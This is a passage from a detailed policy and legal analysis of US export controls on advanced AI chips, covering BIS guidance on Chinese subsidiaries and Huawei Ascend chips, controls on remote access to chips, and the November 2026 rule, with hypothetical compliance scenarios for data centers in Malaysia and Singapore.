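BIS also appeared to consider the 2023 requirement still in force. In its January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026), BIS wrote that it "maintains" a presumption of denial for companies located elsewhere but headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A presumption of denial matters only if sellers need to apply for a license. But BIS had not addressed the question directly, and a distributor would have had to notice this passage in a rule mainly about something else.

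An anonymous paper dated May 29, 2026 drew wider attention to the issue in Washington. It claimed that "the floodgates have quietly opened", Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters. Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in published guidance that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. Its non-enforcement policy did not cover buyers headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, because the requirement for those buyers predated the Diffusion Rule. BIS was therefore enforcing the same provision against some buyers but not others. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added on June 17 that the guidance also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

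### Had there been a gap?

A BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the guidance clarified requirements that had been "in place since 2023". Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, disagreed, saying that the May 2025 announcement had let Chinese companies' subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips without a license and that they had very likely done so "at scale".

Some Trump administration officials had similar worries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described an internal dispute over whether the administration had accidentally created a gap. Tech Times reported that the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but only a little over a year passed between the press release and the guidance. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reported that the officials were concerned Chinese companies had been able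 to get the chips "legally and without a licence".

"Legally" is probably the wrong word, because the Diffusion Rule was still in force and the regulations required a license for these sales throughout the period. Less than three weeks before BIS issued its guidance, GAO had confirmed that the rule remained in effect. The gap was in enforcement, or at least in what sellers could reasonably expect BIS to enforce. BIS's explanation in 2026 was sensible but narrower than the order it had announced in 2025. If BIS had formally suspended the Diffusion Rule's changes to section 744.23, the 2023 wording would have applied again and there would have been much less to argue about.

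The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought is unclear. One anonymous industry source told Reuters that it was in the hundreds of thousands, but Reuters did not report sales records that would confirm this. If they bought 200,000 chips, all B200s, the total would be 7.2 billion TPP, or about 456,000 H100-equivalents. That is nine times the three-year cap that the Diffusion Rule would have placed on Malaysia.

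Nvidia said that the guidance changed nothing for it, because Commerce had already imposed the license requirement on it in a letter. This does not rule out large sales by other companies, since such a letter normally binds only its recipient. A distributor or server maker without one might have read the press release differently.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, concluded from the guidance that American firms had probably "illicitly sold" chips to Chinese companies, and it blamed the Commerce Department for failing to regulate the trade (FDD 2026). The guidance alone does not prove such sales, but BIS evidently thought some data centers might have unlicensed chips. It told "bona fide" operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips. General Prohibition 10 can forbid all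 of these activities when the operator knows the chips were exported unlawfully. Hogan Lovells reads the passage on bona fide operators as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license.

BIS did not offer the same relief to the companies that sold the chips. It referred them to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, through which companies report their own possible violations. According to BIS, a seller that shipped to a Chinese subsidiary without a license broke a rule that had applied since 2023. The seller could answer that BIS had publicly told its staff not to enforce the provision containing that rule. BIS would have a stronger case over sales made after May 31, 2026 than over sales in the preceding year.

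BTW Media's *Commerce closes AI chip overseas subsidiary loophole* reported that Senators Warren and Andy Kim criticized the administration for the delay and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. McGuire also warned of a problem that the guidance had not solved. Because BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, McGuire said, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and other factories no longer had to make extra checks that the advanced AI chips they produced were not for Chinese front companies. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might then have used a front company to have its own designs made abroad.

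## The May 2025 guidance on Huawei chips, model training and diversion

In three guidance documents released on May 13, 2025, BIS explained how it would apply older parts of the EAR to Chinese AI chips, to cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers, and to smuggling. The guidance did not depend on the Diffusion Rule or change the text of the regulations, but it increased companies' legal risk. Many of the older provisions apply only to people who know about a violation or a prohibited use, and a company that has received a government warning will find it harder to argue that it did not know.

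### The case against Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples of chips to which the prohibition presumptively applies. BIS reasoned as follows:

1. The chips exceed the performance limits of category 3A090.
2. Their makers probably used US software, technology or equipment, so the chips are subject to the EAR even though a Chinese company designed them.
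3. Producing the chips therefore required licenses, which the companies involved probably did not have.
4. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone who knows of such a violation from using, buying, selling, financing, storing or servicing the chips, wherever they are.

By commonly cited figures, Huawei's 910B performs about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the 910C about 780 trillion, which gives them TPPs of roughly 5,100 and 12,500. Both exceed the 4,800 limit of 3A090.a, though the 910B only narrowly. Huawei had not yet put the 910D on sale. The presumption also covers unlisted 3A090 chips from any company based in a D:5 country or Macau, including the weaker chips in 3A090.b. A company could rebut it by showing that a particular chip falls below all of 3A090's limits.

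BIS based the claim about US technology on its foreign direct product rules. It said that Chinese chips in this category "likely" involved US design software, US-derived manufacturing equipment, or both, but it gave no evidence about any particular model. The general claim is well founded, because American companies dominate the market for chip design software and few advanced chip factories run without American equipment. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights also reportedly found a processor made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B. To rebut the claim, a company would need proof that neither the designer nor the factory had used the relevant US products, and an ordinary buyer has little chance of getting that proof. The claim would weaken if Chinese suppliers replaced the American ones.

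BIS said a license was probably needed when the designer sent its design files to the factory, when the factory sent back finished chips, and when a company on the Entity List took part. The Entity List names foreign companies and organizations that face additional license requirements. Huawei has been on it since 2019, so the third reason is stronger for its Ascend chips than for chips from an unlisted Chinese designer.

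A valid license would be the clearest rebuttal. BIS issues these licenses, so it should know whether Huawei or its manufacturers received one, but it told buyers to get confirmation from their suppliers that both the production technology and the finished chips had the necessary authorization. The only exception was for people who obtain a chip solely to analyze its technical capabilities, including through destructive testing.

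### What counts as knowledge

Under General Prohibition 10, knowing about a violation includes being aware of a "high probability" that it has occurred, and BIS's guidance uses the same phrase to describe the need for a license. Lichtenbaum (2025), a Covington lawyer who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, argues in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that this put the whole industry on notice. A company that uses one of the chips may now be liable if it cannot show that BIS authorized the chip's production.

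BIS had mostly applied General Prohibition 10 to companies that reported their own violations. A company that discovered it had exported a machine unlawfully, for instance, had to stop servicing it until BIS gave permission. Lichtenbaum traces the newer approach to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in violation of US controls. Anyone who serviced a listed plane could then be liable.

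BIS identified individual aircraft based on particular flights, but for Ascend chips it listed whole product lines and inferred the violations from how companies usually make such chips. Such a warning helps establish what a buyer knew, but it does not prove that a violation occurred, which BIS would presumably also have to do in a contested case.

### From "anywhere in the world" to "risks"

BIS's first announcement of the guidance was worded more strongly than the guidance itself. The Japan Times reports that the original press release said using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS later changed this passage to say it was "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

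The change did not alter the law, and the guidance had contained the softer wording from the start, or very nearly. An Associated Press report on China's first reaction, carried by Newsday, quoted the warning that using the chips "risks violating" US controls. BIS also kept its claim to worldwide reach, since the guidance still warns companies "in the United States and abroad".

The revised press release is more accurate. Whether someone violates General Prohibition 10 depends on how the chip was made, whether BIS licensed its production, and what the user knows. In the original wording, BIS treated all of these questions as settled. But the edit did not change the legal risk for a company deciding whether to buy Ascend chips.

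### China's response

China objected to both versions. The United States and China had just agreed in Geneva to reduce their tariffs on each other, with the US rate falling from 145% to 30%, according to Fortune (2025). China's commerce ministry accused Washington of undermining that agreement. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that on May 19 the ministry acknowledged that BIS had adjusted the press release but said the "discriminatory nature" of the guidance was unchanged.

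Two days later the ministry threatened legal action, saying that any organization or individual who implemented the US measures, or helped to do so, might be violating Chinese laws including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. That law, passed in 2021, lets Chinese companies sue organizations or individuals that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. SMM's *US Attempts to Ban China's Advanced Computing Chips Globally* (2025) contains an English text of the statement.

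A company doing business in both countries could therefore face a US penalty for buying Ascend chips and a lawsuit in China for refusing them. The risk of a lawsuit depends partly on why the company refuses. A company that chooses Nvidia chips because it prefers Nvidia's software is not obviously implementing a US measure, but one that cancels a Huawei order and cites the guidance might be.

China later opened a wider investigation into whether US semiconductor measures discriminated against it. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, referred to export controls on advanced computing and AI when it announced the investigation, but did not name the Ascend guidance. It is unclear whether China has taken action against any company for following the guidance.

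### A Malaysian data center that buys Ascend servers

Suppose a Malaysian company orders servers containing 3,000 Ascend 910C chips. It has no American owners or employees, and the servers come directly from China. The company still falls under General Prohibition 10, which applies to people of any nationality dealing with an item subject to the EAR.

The company should first ask Huawei to confirm that the design files and finished chips had US authorization. If Huawei cannot, ordering the servers could be a violation even before they arrive. A Malaysian bank that finances the order and a shipping company that delivers it could also be liable if they know about the chips.

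If the data center is already running the servers, it would have to stop until it had confirmation or permission from BIS, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025). Switching them off may not be enough. General Prohibition 10 also covers storing or disposing of an item, so a company that wanted to comply might need permission just to get rid of its servers. BIS did not offer the kind of relief it gave "bona fide" data center operators in its May 2026 guidance on US chips.

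BIS would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States. It could instead deny the company access to products subject to the EAR, which include Nvidia's chips and many ordinary servers. Losing that access would be a serious threat to a data center that also serves customers on Nvidia hardware, but much less of one to a company that has already decided to use only Chinese equipment.

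The Malaysian government nearly tested the guidance within a week of its release. On May 19, 2025, deputy communications minister Teo Nie Ching announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI servers by 2026. Teo's office then retracted the statement without explanation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). Taipei Times (2025) reported that Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. Skyvast, the company promoting the project with Huawei, is private and has no government ownership, according to Developing Telecoms.

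A Malaysian ministry distanced the government from the project and said the country was committed to all applicable export control laws. The timing suggests that US pressure contributed to the retraction, but Teo's office may also have mistakenly announced a private company's plan as a government one.

### A US company whose supplier uses Ascend chips

Suppose an American electronics company buys circuit boards from a Shenzhen manufacturer that inspects them with AI software running on Ascend servers. The purchase is probably lawful under the wording of General Prohibition 10, because the American company does not own the servers and is not buying or using their chips. The risk increases if the company becomes more involved with the servers.

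| What the US company does | Position under General Prohibition 10 |
|---|---|
| Buys circuit boards that the supplier inspected with Ascend chips | Probably not covered |
| Lends the supplier money to buy the servers | Covered, because the prohibition includes financing |
| Pays the supplier to run its own AI model on the chips | Possibly "use"; BIS does not address this in the guidance |
| Sends software updates that support the chips | BIS officials consider this servicing the chips |
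| Sells network cards for the supplier to install in the servers | BIS officials say this is covered; the legal basis is doubtful |

The last two answers come from Lichtenbaum, who reports that BIS officials told industry groups the agency would treat most activities connected with these chips as raising a General Prohibition 10 issue. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis unclear. A company that supplies a part for another firm to put in an Ascend server is arguably not using or servicing the Ascend chip, the item made in violation of the rules. The argument about software updates is easier to accept, since a chip's supporting software must be maintained for the chip to remain useful. But in both cases BIS gave its interpretation in conversations rather than in an official document that companies could rely on or challenge.

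Lichtenbaum suggests that US companies find out whether their customers use such chips and ask them to confirm that they comply with the EAR. But a Chinese manufacturer that signs the confirmation, or loses a contract for refusing, could claim that the American company is implementing a US measure of the kind China's commerce ministry warned about.

### Training models for customers in embargoed countries

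Besides its guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on US hardware that Chinese companies use without owning it. Controls on shipments to China do not stop a Chinese developer from renting H100s in a Malaysian data center and training a model on them over the internet.

BIS described three activities that may require a license when they involve training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau:

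- A seller exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training.
- A cloud provider or another company already has the chips and puts them to this new use, or passes them to someone who will.
- A US person supports the training, for example as a contractor or employee.

Under the second activity, a cloud provider that received its chips lawfully could still need a license later when it accepted a new customer, because a new use can count as an in-country transfer even if the chips never move. BIS did not mention chips subject to the EAR as a condition for US persons, so an American engineer in Singapore might need a license to help with the training even if the data center used only Chinese chips.

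The license requirement applies only when someone also knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Crowell & Moring's summary omits this condition and describes the controls as applying when someone knows that a model is for a company from an embargoed country. BIS's text supports the narrower reading, because the condition appears in the sentence that introduces all three activities.

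A Malaysian cloud provider might have three Chinese customers. The first is a retailer training a shopping assistant, and the provider has no reason to suspect anything else. The policy statement does not require a license for this work. The second has said that it is developing a model to analyze satellite images for a Chinese military intelligence unit, so a license is clearly necessary. The third is an AI start-up that declines to explain what its model is for. Whether the provider needs a license in this case depends on what it could be said to know, and BIS warned companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding questions so that they can claim ignorance.

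BIS made the third case riskier by stating that access to advanced chips for training has the "potential" to enable military intelligence and weapons uses in these countries. Miller & Chevalier reads this as notice that could allow BIS to attribute knowledge to a cloud provider in some cases. But a general statement that Chinese companies might use AI for military purposes is weak evidence about any one customer. If it were enough by itself, every Chinese customer would meet the military condition, and the condition would have no effect.

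The policy statement also covers less than BIS's press release suggested. In the release, BIS warned about the "training and inference" of Chinese models (inference means running a model after training), but the policy statement covers only training. It also sets no minimum amount of computing power, so a small training run for a weapons program could require a license, while a very large one for a retailer would not.

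Beyond the license requirement, BIS said that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Crowell & Moring compares this to a secondary sanction, in which a government penalizes foreign companies for business that its own laws do not directly prohibit. A cloud provider on the list could lose access to new Nvidia chips. For a company that depends on those chips, this risk was probably a stronger reason to turn away Chinese developers than the license requirement was.

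In November 2026, BIS added an explicit license requirement for chips going to data centers that provide significant computing power to such companies, whether or not the use is military.

### Warning signs and checks for sellers

The third document was for companies that sell advanced chips or servers. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs of smuggling and seven checks. They mostly concern four questions:

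| Question | Examples of warning signs | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the customer new to this business? | It bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or bought far more afterward | Look up when it was founded and whether the order fits its business |
| Who and where is the customer? | It has a residential or virtual office address, almost no online presence, or an undisclosed parent company | Examine its ownership and get a signed statement about the final user |
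| Can the site run the chips? | The data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | Get written confirmation and visit the site or send an auditor |
| Who will use them remotely? | A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Ask whether it trains models for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau |

A company that started buying advanced chips after the first controls of October 2022 might exist to get around them, but that timing would also fit a large share of legitimate start-ups. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and most of the companies that entered the AI business because of it had no earlier purchases. The timing is useful as a warning sign mainly in combination with others, such as an address at a law office and a refusal to name the parent company.

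The question about power and cooling better distinguishes real data centers from fake ones. Someone who plans to resell 5,000 H100s in China has no reason to build a site that can run them, and an inadequate power supply is hard to hide from a visitor. The check is less useful if the chips are delivered to a real data center and moved after the inspection. BIS did not recommend any way to confirm a chip's location later, such as measuring response times, which it had suggested for national VEUs.

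BIS also advised extra scrutiny of data centers with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for servers containing advanced chips, enough for roughly 7,000 H100s. A Chinese developer could stay under the threshold by renting from several smaller sites, although using the chips together for one training run would then be harder.

None of the checks is legally required in itself, but a seller that ignores an obvious warning sign gives BIS evidence that it knew about a violation or deliberately avoided finding out. Hughes Hubbard expected BIS to use all three documents as groundwork for enforcement against companies that knew a violation was highly likely.

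BIS's suggestions to sellers were stricter for cloud providers than the license requirement in its policy statement. That requirement covered training only when someone knew of a military intelligence or weapons use, but BIS suggested that sellers ask cloud providers to confirm that they did no training at all for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. A provider that trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer could not truthfully confirm this, even if it needed no license for the work, so it would have to give up the customer or find a less cautious supplier.

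The guidance also bears on the dispute over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On the same day that BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it told sellers to find out whether a customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. This suggests that BIS did not mean to let such subsidiaries buy chips freely. But the only license requirements it told sellers to mention to customers were those based on the destination. A seller could have concluded that a Chinese parent company called for caution but did not by itself require a license.

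### Ascend exports and enforcement through 2026

BIS said it would update its list of Chinese chips as needed. The list still contained only the original three in November 2025, and it is unclear whether BIS has added any since. Adding one would make little legal difference, because the presumption already covers every Chinese chip in 3A090. It is also unclear whether BIS has penalized anyone for using an Ascend chip.

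Huawei kept looking for foreign customers after the guidance. By July 2025, it had approached potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about the Ascend 910B, according to a Bloomberg report described by Law (2025). More than a year later, Huawei had not publicly confirmed an export of Ascend chips. This is only weak evidence that the guidance deterred buyers, since Huawei also had trouble making enough chips.

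In August 2026, Huawei was bidding to supply 2,008 Ascend chips to the Egyptian government. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) reports that 1,408 would be from the newer 950 series and the other 600 would be either 950s or 910Bs. If a 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, as Huawei's published specifications imply, the order would match the processing performance of roughly 900 to 1,000 H100s. That is less than one buyer could have imported each year under the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders.

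The US State Department responded by contacting Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival bid. Egypt had not announced a winner at the time of the report. Egypt has needed US licensing approval for advanced chips since 2023, which also gave the United States some influence, but it was unclear whether US officials had raised this with Cairo.

In September 2026, Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend chips for a government AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The chips under consideration were among those in the 2025 guidance, according to Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026). The government had not made a final decision, but it was seriously considering Huawei for its own project after distancing itself from another Huawei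 project in 2025.

Malaysian officials were more cautious about companies on the Entity List. In November 2026, they advised data centers not to host, lease space to or provide services to seven companies on the list, including Megaspeed of Singapore (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). The United States had listed the seven for acting against its national security or foreign policy interests (Goh, *US AI chip blacklist*, 2026). This is the usual ground for a listing, so it does not show that BIS was carrying out the threat in its policy statement.

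The November 2026 rule strengthened the US legal position on any Ascend sale to Malaysia. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. If an Ascend chip is subject to the EAR because of the US technology used to make it, the new license requirement for Malaysia would presumably apply to it. BIS could then object to the shipment without first showing that Huawei or its manufacturer had violated US rules when making the chip.

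## From a withdrawn draft to the November 2026 rule

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, it promised a replacement. The first draft of that replacement, in early 2026, would have kept a worldwide licensing system, and the administration dropped it within weeks. The rule that took effect in November 2026 is narrower and deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad and with five countries where BIS saw a high risk of diversion.

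### The withdrawn draft

BIS sent the draft, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", for White House review on February 26, 2026, and the Commerce Department withdrew it on March 13.

Reuters and Bloomberg reported in early March that officials were considering a plan to require licenses for buyers almost everywhere, with stricter reviews for larger clusters. An order of up to about 1,000 chips would have had a fairly simple review. For 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government might have had to give security assurances or invest in AI data centers in the United States.

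The Diffusion Rule had also called for assurances from governments, but not investment. It had set a fixed cap for each Tier 2 country, whereas the draft reportedly let governments negotiate for very large clusters. If the chips were Nvidia's B200s, 200,000 of them would have a total TPP of 7.2 billion, about nine times the old country cap.

It is unclear why the department dropped the draft. Its similarity to the rule it was meant to replace was probably one difficulty. The administration had criticized the Diffusion Rule for burdening companies and offending dozens of countries, and a new worldwide license requirement would have drawn the same complaints.

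By late August, officials had turned to a smaller plan. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that the United States might extend its controls from shipments of chips to their remote use, which could mean more compliance work for cloud providers in Southeast Asia. This became the first half of the November rule. The article did not mention the second half, a license requirement for five named countries.

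### A license for chips that Chinese companies rent

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could usually rent them in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed that position in 2014. The May 2025 policy statement required a license only when someone knew that the AI training would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

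In the November 2026 rule, BIS left the old opinion partly in place. It still does not treat renting out a chip as an export. Instead, it requires a license to export, reexport or transfer the chip itself if the supplier knows that it will go into a certain kind of data center. The requirement applies when the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or have an ultimate parent there:

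$$12{,}000{,}000 \div 15{,}800 \approx 760 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

A data center would reach the threshold with about 330 B200s. Morrison Foerster notes that the control also covers the weaker chips in 3A090.b, which the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement did not cover.

This threshold is low compared with the clusters of leading American developers. A cluster of 760 H100s needs only about one megawatt of power, a tenth of the size at which BIS advised sellers in 2025 to look more closely at a data center. It would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. But it could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months, which makes the low threshold easier to understand.

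BIS meant the control to cover running models as well as training them. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run a chatbot for Malaysian users falls under the control, even if it trains nothing there.

BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or chooses videos on social media, because it considered them less of a security threat. The exception depends on how the customer uses the chips, which a cloud provider may find hard to see. For example, a Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 H100s for its recommendations and use some of them at night to train a language model.

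BIS reviews applications case by case. A Chinese company's subsidiary that wants to buy the same chips in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, so the US government still treats renting more leniently than owning.

Chinese companies can apparently still rent chips inside the United States without a license under this control. A shipment from Nvidia to a data center in Virginia is not an export, and BIS said the restriction applies to "overseas data centers". The control does cover American companies' foreign sites, so an American cloud company in Japan that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers is treated the same as a Japanese one.

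### How to count to 12 million

TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done, so the threshold, read literally, depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long it uses them. A Chinese developer that rents 700 H100s all year has access to 11.1 million TPP and stays below the threshold. Another that rents 800 for a single day has access to 12.6 million and exceeds it, although it gets less than 1% as much computing.

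BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a cloud company has three sites in Malaysia, each with 300 H100s for Chinese customers. If the sites are linked, they provide a total of 14.2 million TPP and need a license. If they run separately, each is well below the threshold.

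The cloud company could therefore avoid the license by cutting one site off from the others. This is a minor flaw, because its customers would then have trouble using all 900 chips for one training run. A bigger weakness is that a developer might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. No provider would exceed the threshold, and the providers might not know about each other. The developer would have 7,000 chips, enough to run ten smaller projects, though perhaps not one large one.

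It is less clear how to treat several customers at one site. BIS used the word "aggregate", and the control covers computing power provided to "companies", plural, which suggests adding all Chinese customers together. But other wording refers to access for "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own threshold. A provider with 50 small Chinese customers that use 20 H100s each would count 1,000 H100s under the first reading, but only 20 for each customer under the second. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how to calculate the total among the main subjects on which companies should comment.

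Selling through an intermediary does not exempt a provider, because BIS included "direct or indirect access". A provider that rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore reseller needs to know who the reseller's customers are. BIS expects data centers, chip factories and exporters to investigate customers' ownership, including indirect ownership and control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

Server makers also cannot avoid the control by building a US chip into a foreign product. For many goods, the EAR do not apply to foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American parts (the *de minimis* level), but the new control has no such minimum when a supplier knows about the prohibited use.

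### New customers and existing services

A data center can come under the control years after it receives its chips. If it had no Chinese customers when the chips arrived but later provides a Chinese customer with more than 12 million TPP, whoever makes the change needs a license, whether that is the owner, the operator or someone else. The new use counts as an in-country transfer, even if the operator took no part in the original purchase.

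Data centers that already served Chinese customers were harder to bring under the rule because they had received their chips before the control existed and were not changing how they used them. BIS gave them 90 days, from November 19, 2026 to February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they wanted to keep serving those customers. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

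That phrase is milder than the usual threat of a fine. BIS may have chosen it because the agency's legal position is weaker here. If a provider merely continues a service it began lawfully, it is not obvious which export, reexport or transfer the license would authorize. But BIS can deny the provider more chips, which would hurt any cloud company that plans to keep growing.

Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of such earlier services "contestable". A provider could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, under which cloud computing was not subject to the EAR. Its argument would be weaker if it had bought its chips after May 2025 and knew that a customer was training models for military intelligence, because BIS had warned that this might need a license.

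The deadline may also cause practical problems, because a provider has to obtain a license within 90 days, not just apply for one, and so depends on how quickly BIS decides. Under a separate provision, if chips were already on their way to a buyer when the rule took effect and meet certain conditions, the seller has 30 days to complete the delivery under the old terms.

### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

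Under the second new control, exporters have needed a license since November 19 to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company needs a license to sell its chips to another Malaysian company.

BIS chose the five because of what it called a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions, tighter chip controls and a lower status in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. It could put foreign companies that take part in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

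Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need a license under this requirement if the seller reports the transactions. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one each want 10,000 H100s for sites in Johor, the American company can get its chips while the Malaysian company waits for BIS to decide on a license.

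BIS has some reason to trust the American buyer more, because it can inspect the company's records, fine it, and prosecute its executives in the United States. But the location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to what happens inside its data centers. The American company might rent its chips to a reseller that it has not checked, while a careful Malaysian operator might serve only local banks. The remote-access control covers part of this risk because it applies to both companies, but it does not prevent someone from removing chips from a building.

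The exclusion may cover some chips that American companies do not own. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to a qualifying American "ultimate consignee" (the final recipient) or end user. A Malaysian developer that buys 10,000 H100s for a site rented entirely by an American cloud company could argue that the tenant is the end user. If BIS accepts this argument, local developers will have a strong reason to look for American tenants.

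For some small buyers, the November 2026 rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule would have been. A Malaysian university could have imported 1,000 H100s a year under License Exception LPP. BIS removed that exception and does not appear to have created another for small orders, so the university now needs a license. Poland and India gained the most. Buyers there would have competed for space under a cap of 50,000 H100s. They now need no license for any quantity unless a control based on ownership or use applies, such as the one on serving Chinese customers.

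BIS also made it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that certain advanced chips fall outside 3A090.a when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a place to which exporting such chips requires a license.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

The formal repeal appeared in the Federal Register at 91 FR 74970, the citation that Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, gives in an investor newsletter. BIS removed

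- the worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, and with it the caps for Tier 2 countries;
- License Exception AIA, for buyers based in Tier 1, and License Exception LPP, for small orders;
- category 4E091, the control on model weights.

The Diffusion Rule created three new license exceptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS kept only License Exception ACM, which is for companies that develop, produce or store chips. ACM probably matters more now than it did in 2025. Malaysia packages and assembles many chips for other countries, and without the exception its factories might need a license to receive them.

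BIS also kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Many of these chips go straight from factories in Taiwan to buyers outside the United States. Before 2025, whether the rule covered these chips depended on their destination or buyer. If BIS had gone back to that version, a chip sent from Taiwan to a German data center might not have been subject to the EAR. BIS would then have struggled to enforce a remote-access control that applies to data centers "wherever located".

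BIS replaced the worldwide license requirement with the earlier requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The repeal therefore changed little for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. BIS also stated in the rule that companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau need a license wherever they operate, which should prevent another dispute over Chinese subsidiaries.

| | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
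|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license for chips | Buyers in every country, with exceptions for companies based in Tier 1 and for small orders | Buyers in the older controlled countries and the five new ones, buyers based in D:5 countries or Macau, and suppliers of data centers that provide enough computing power to such companies |
| American companies abroad | No license in Tier 1; percentage limits elsewhere for universal VEUs | No license in the five new countries if the seller files reports |
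| Caps | 790 million TPP for each Tier 2 country through 2027, with separate allowances for VEUs | None |
| Remote access | Limits mainly on training models above 10^26 operations for customers based outside Tier 1 | License needed above 12 million TPP for customers based in D:5 countries or Macau, for training or running models |
| Security terms | Detailed conditions for VEUs and for places that store controlled weights | No equivalent standard list; companies must check their customers and who owns them |

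The two rules differ most in how they treat security inside a data center. Under the Diffusion Rule, a large operator in Malaysia could have obtained far more chips than other buyers if it accepted guards, outside assessors, network controls and inspections. The November 2026 rule requires a license whether or not the operator has these protections. BIS can still require them as conditions of a license, but there is no list an operator can check in advance to see what it will have to build.

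The newer rule is stricter on remote access. A German data center could have rented 10,000 H100s to a Chinese developer for a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations without breaking its promises under License Exception AIA. Now a supplier that knows about the plan needs a license to sell the data center the chips, and the data center needs one if it takes on the developer later.

### A Singapore cloud company with a Chinese customer

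A cloud company headquartered in Singapore owns 2,000 H100s at one site. It bought them in early 2026, when no one was enforcing a license requirement for Singaporean buyers. It rents 500 to an AI start-up based in Shenzhen and the rest to customers in Singapore and Australia.

On November 19, the company can continue as before. The start-up has access to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, and the company does not need a license under the new Singapore requirement for chips it already owns and is not transferring.

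In December, the start-up asks for another 500 H100s, which would bring its total to 1,000, or 15.8 million TPP. The Singapore company therefore needs a license before it agrees. The chips stay in the same racks, but their use changes. BIS would review the application case by case, and the company should be ready to explain what the start-up is training and who owns it.

The company might refuse the start-up and instead offer 300 of the chips to a bank in Hong Kong, which counts as part of China. The start-up and the bank would have 800 H100s between them, or 12.6 million TPP. If BIS adds customers' totals together, the company needs a license for this sale too. It is safer to assume that BIS does, at least until it explains how to count.

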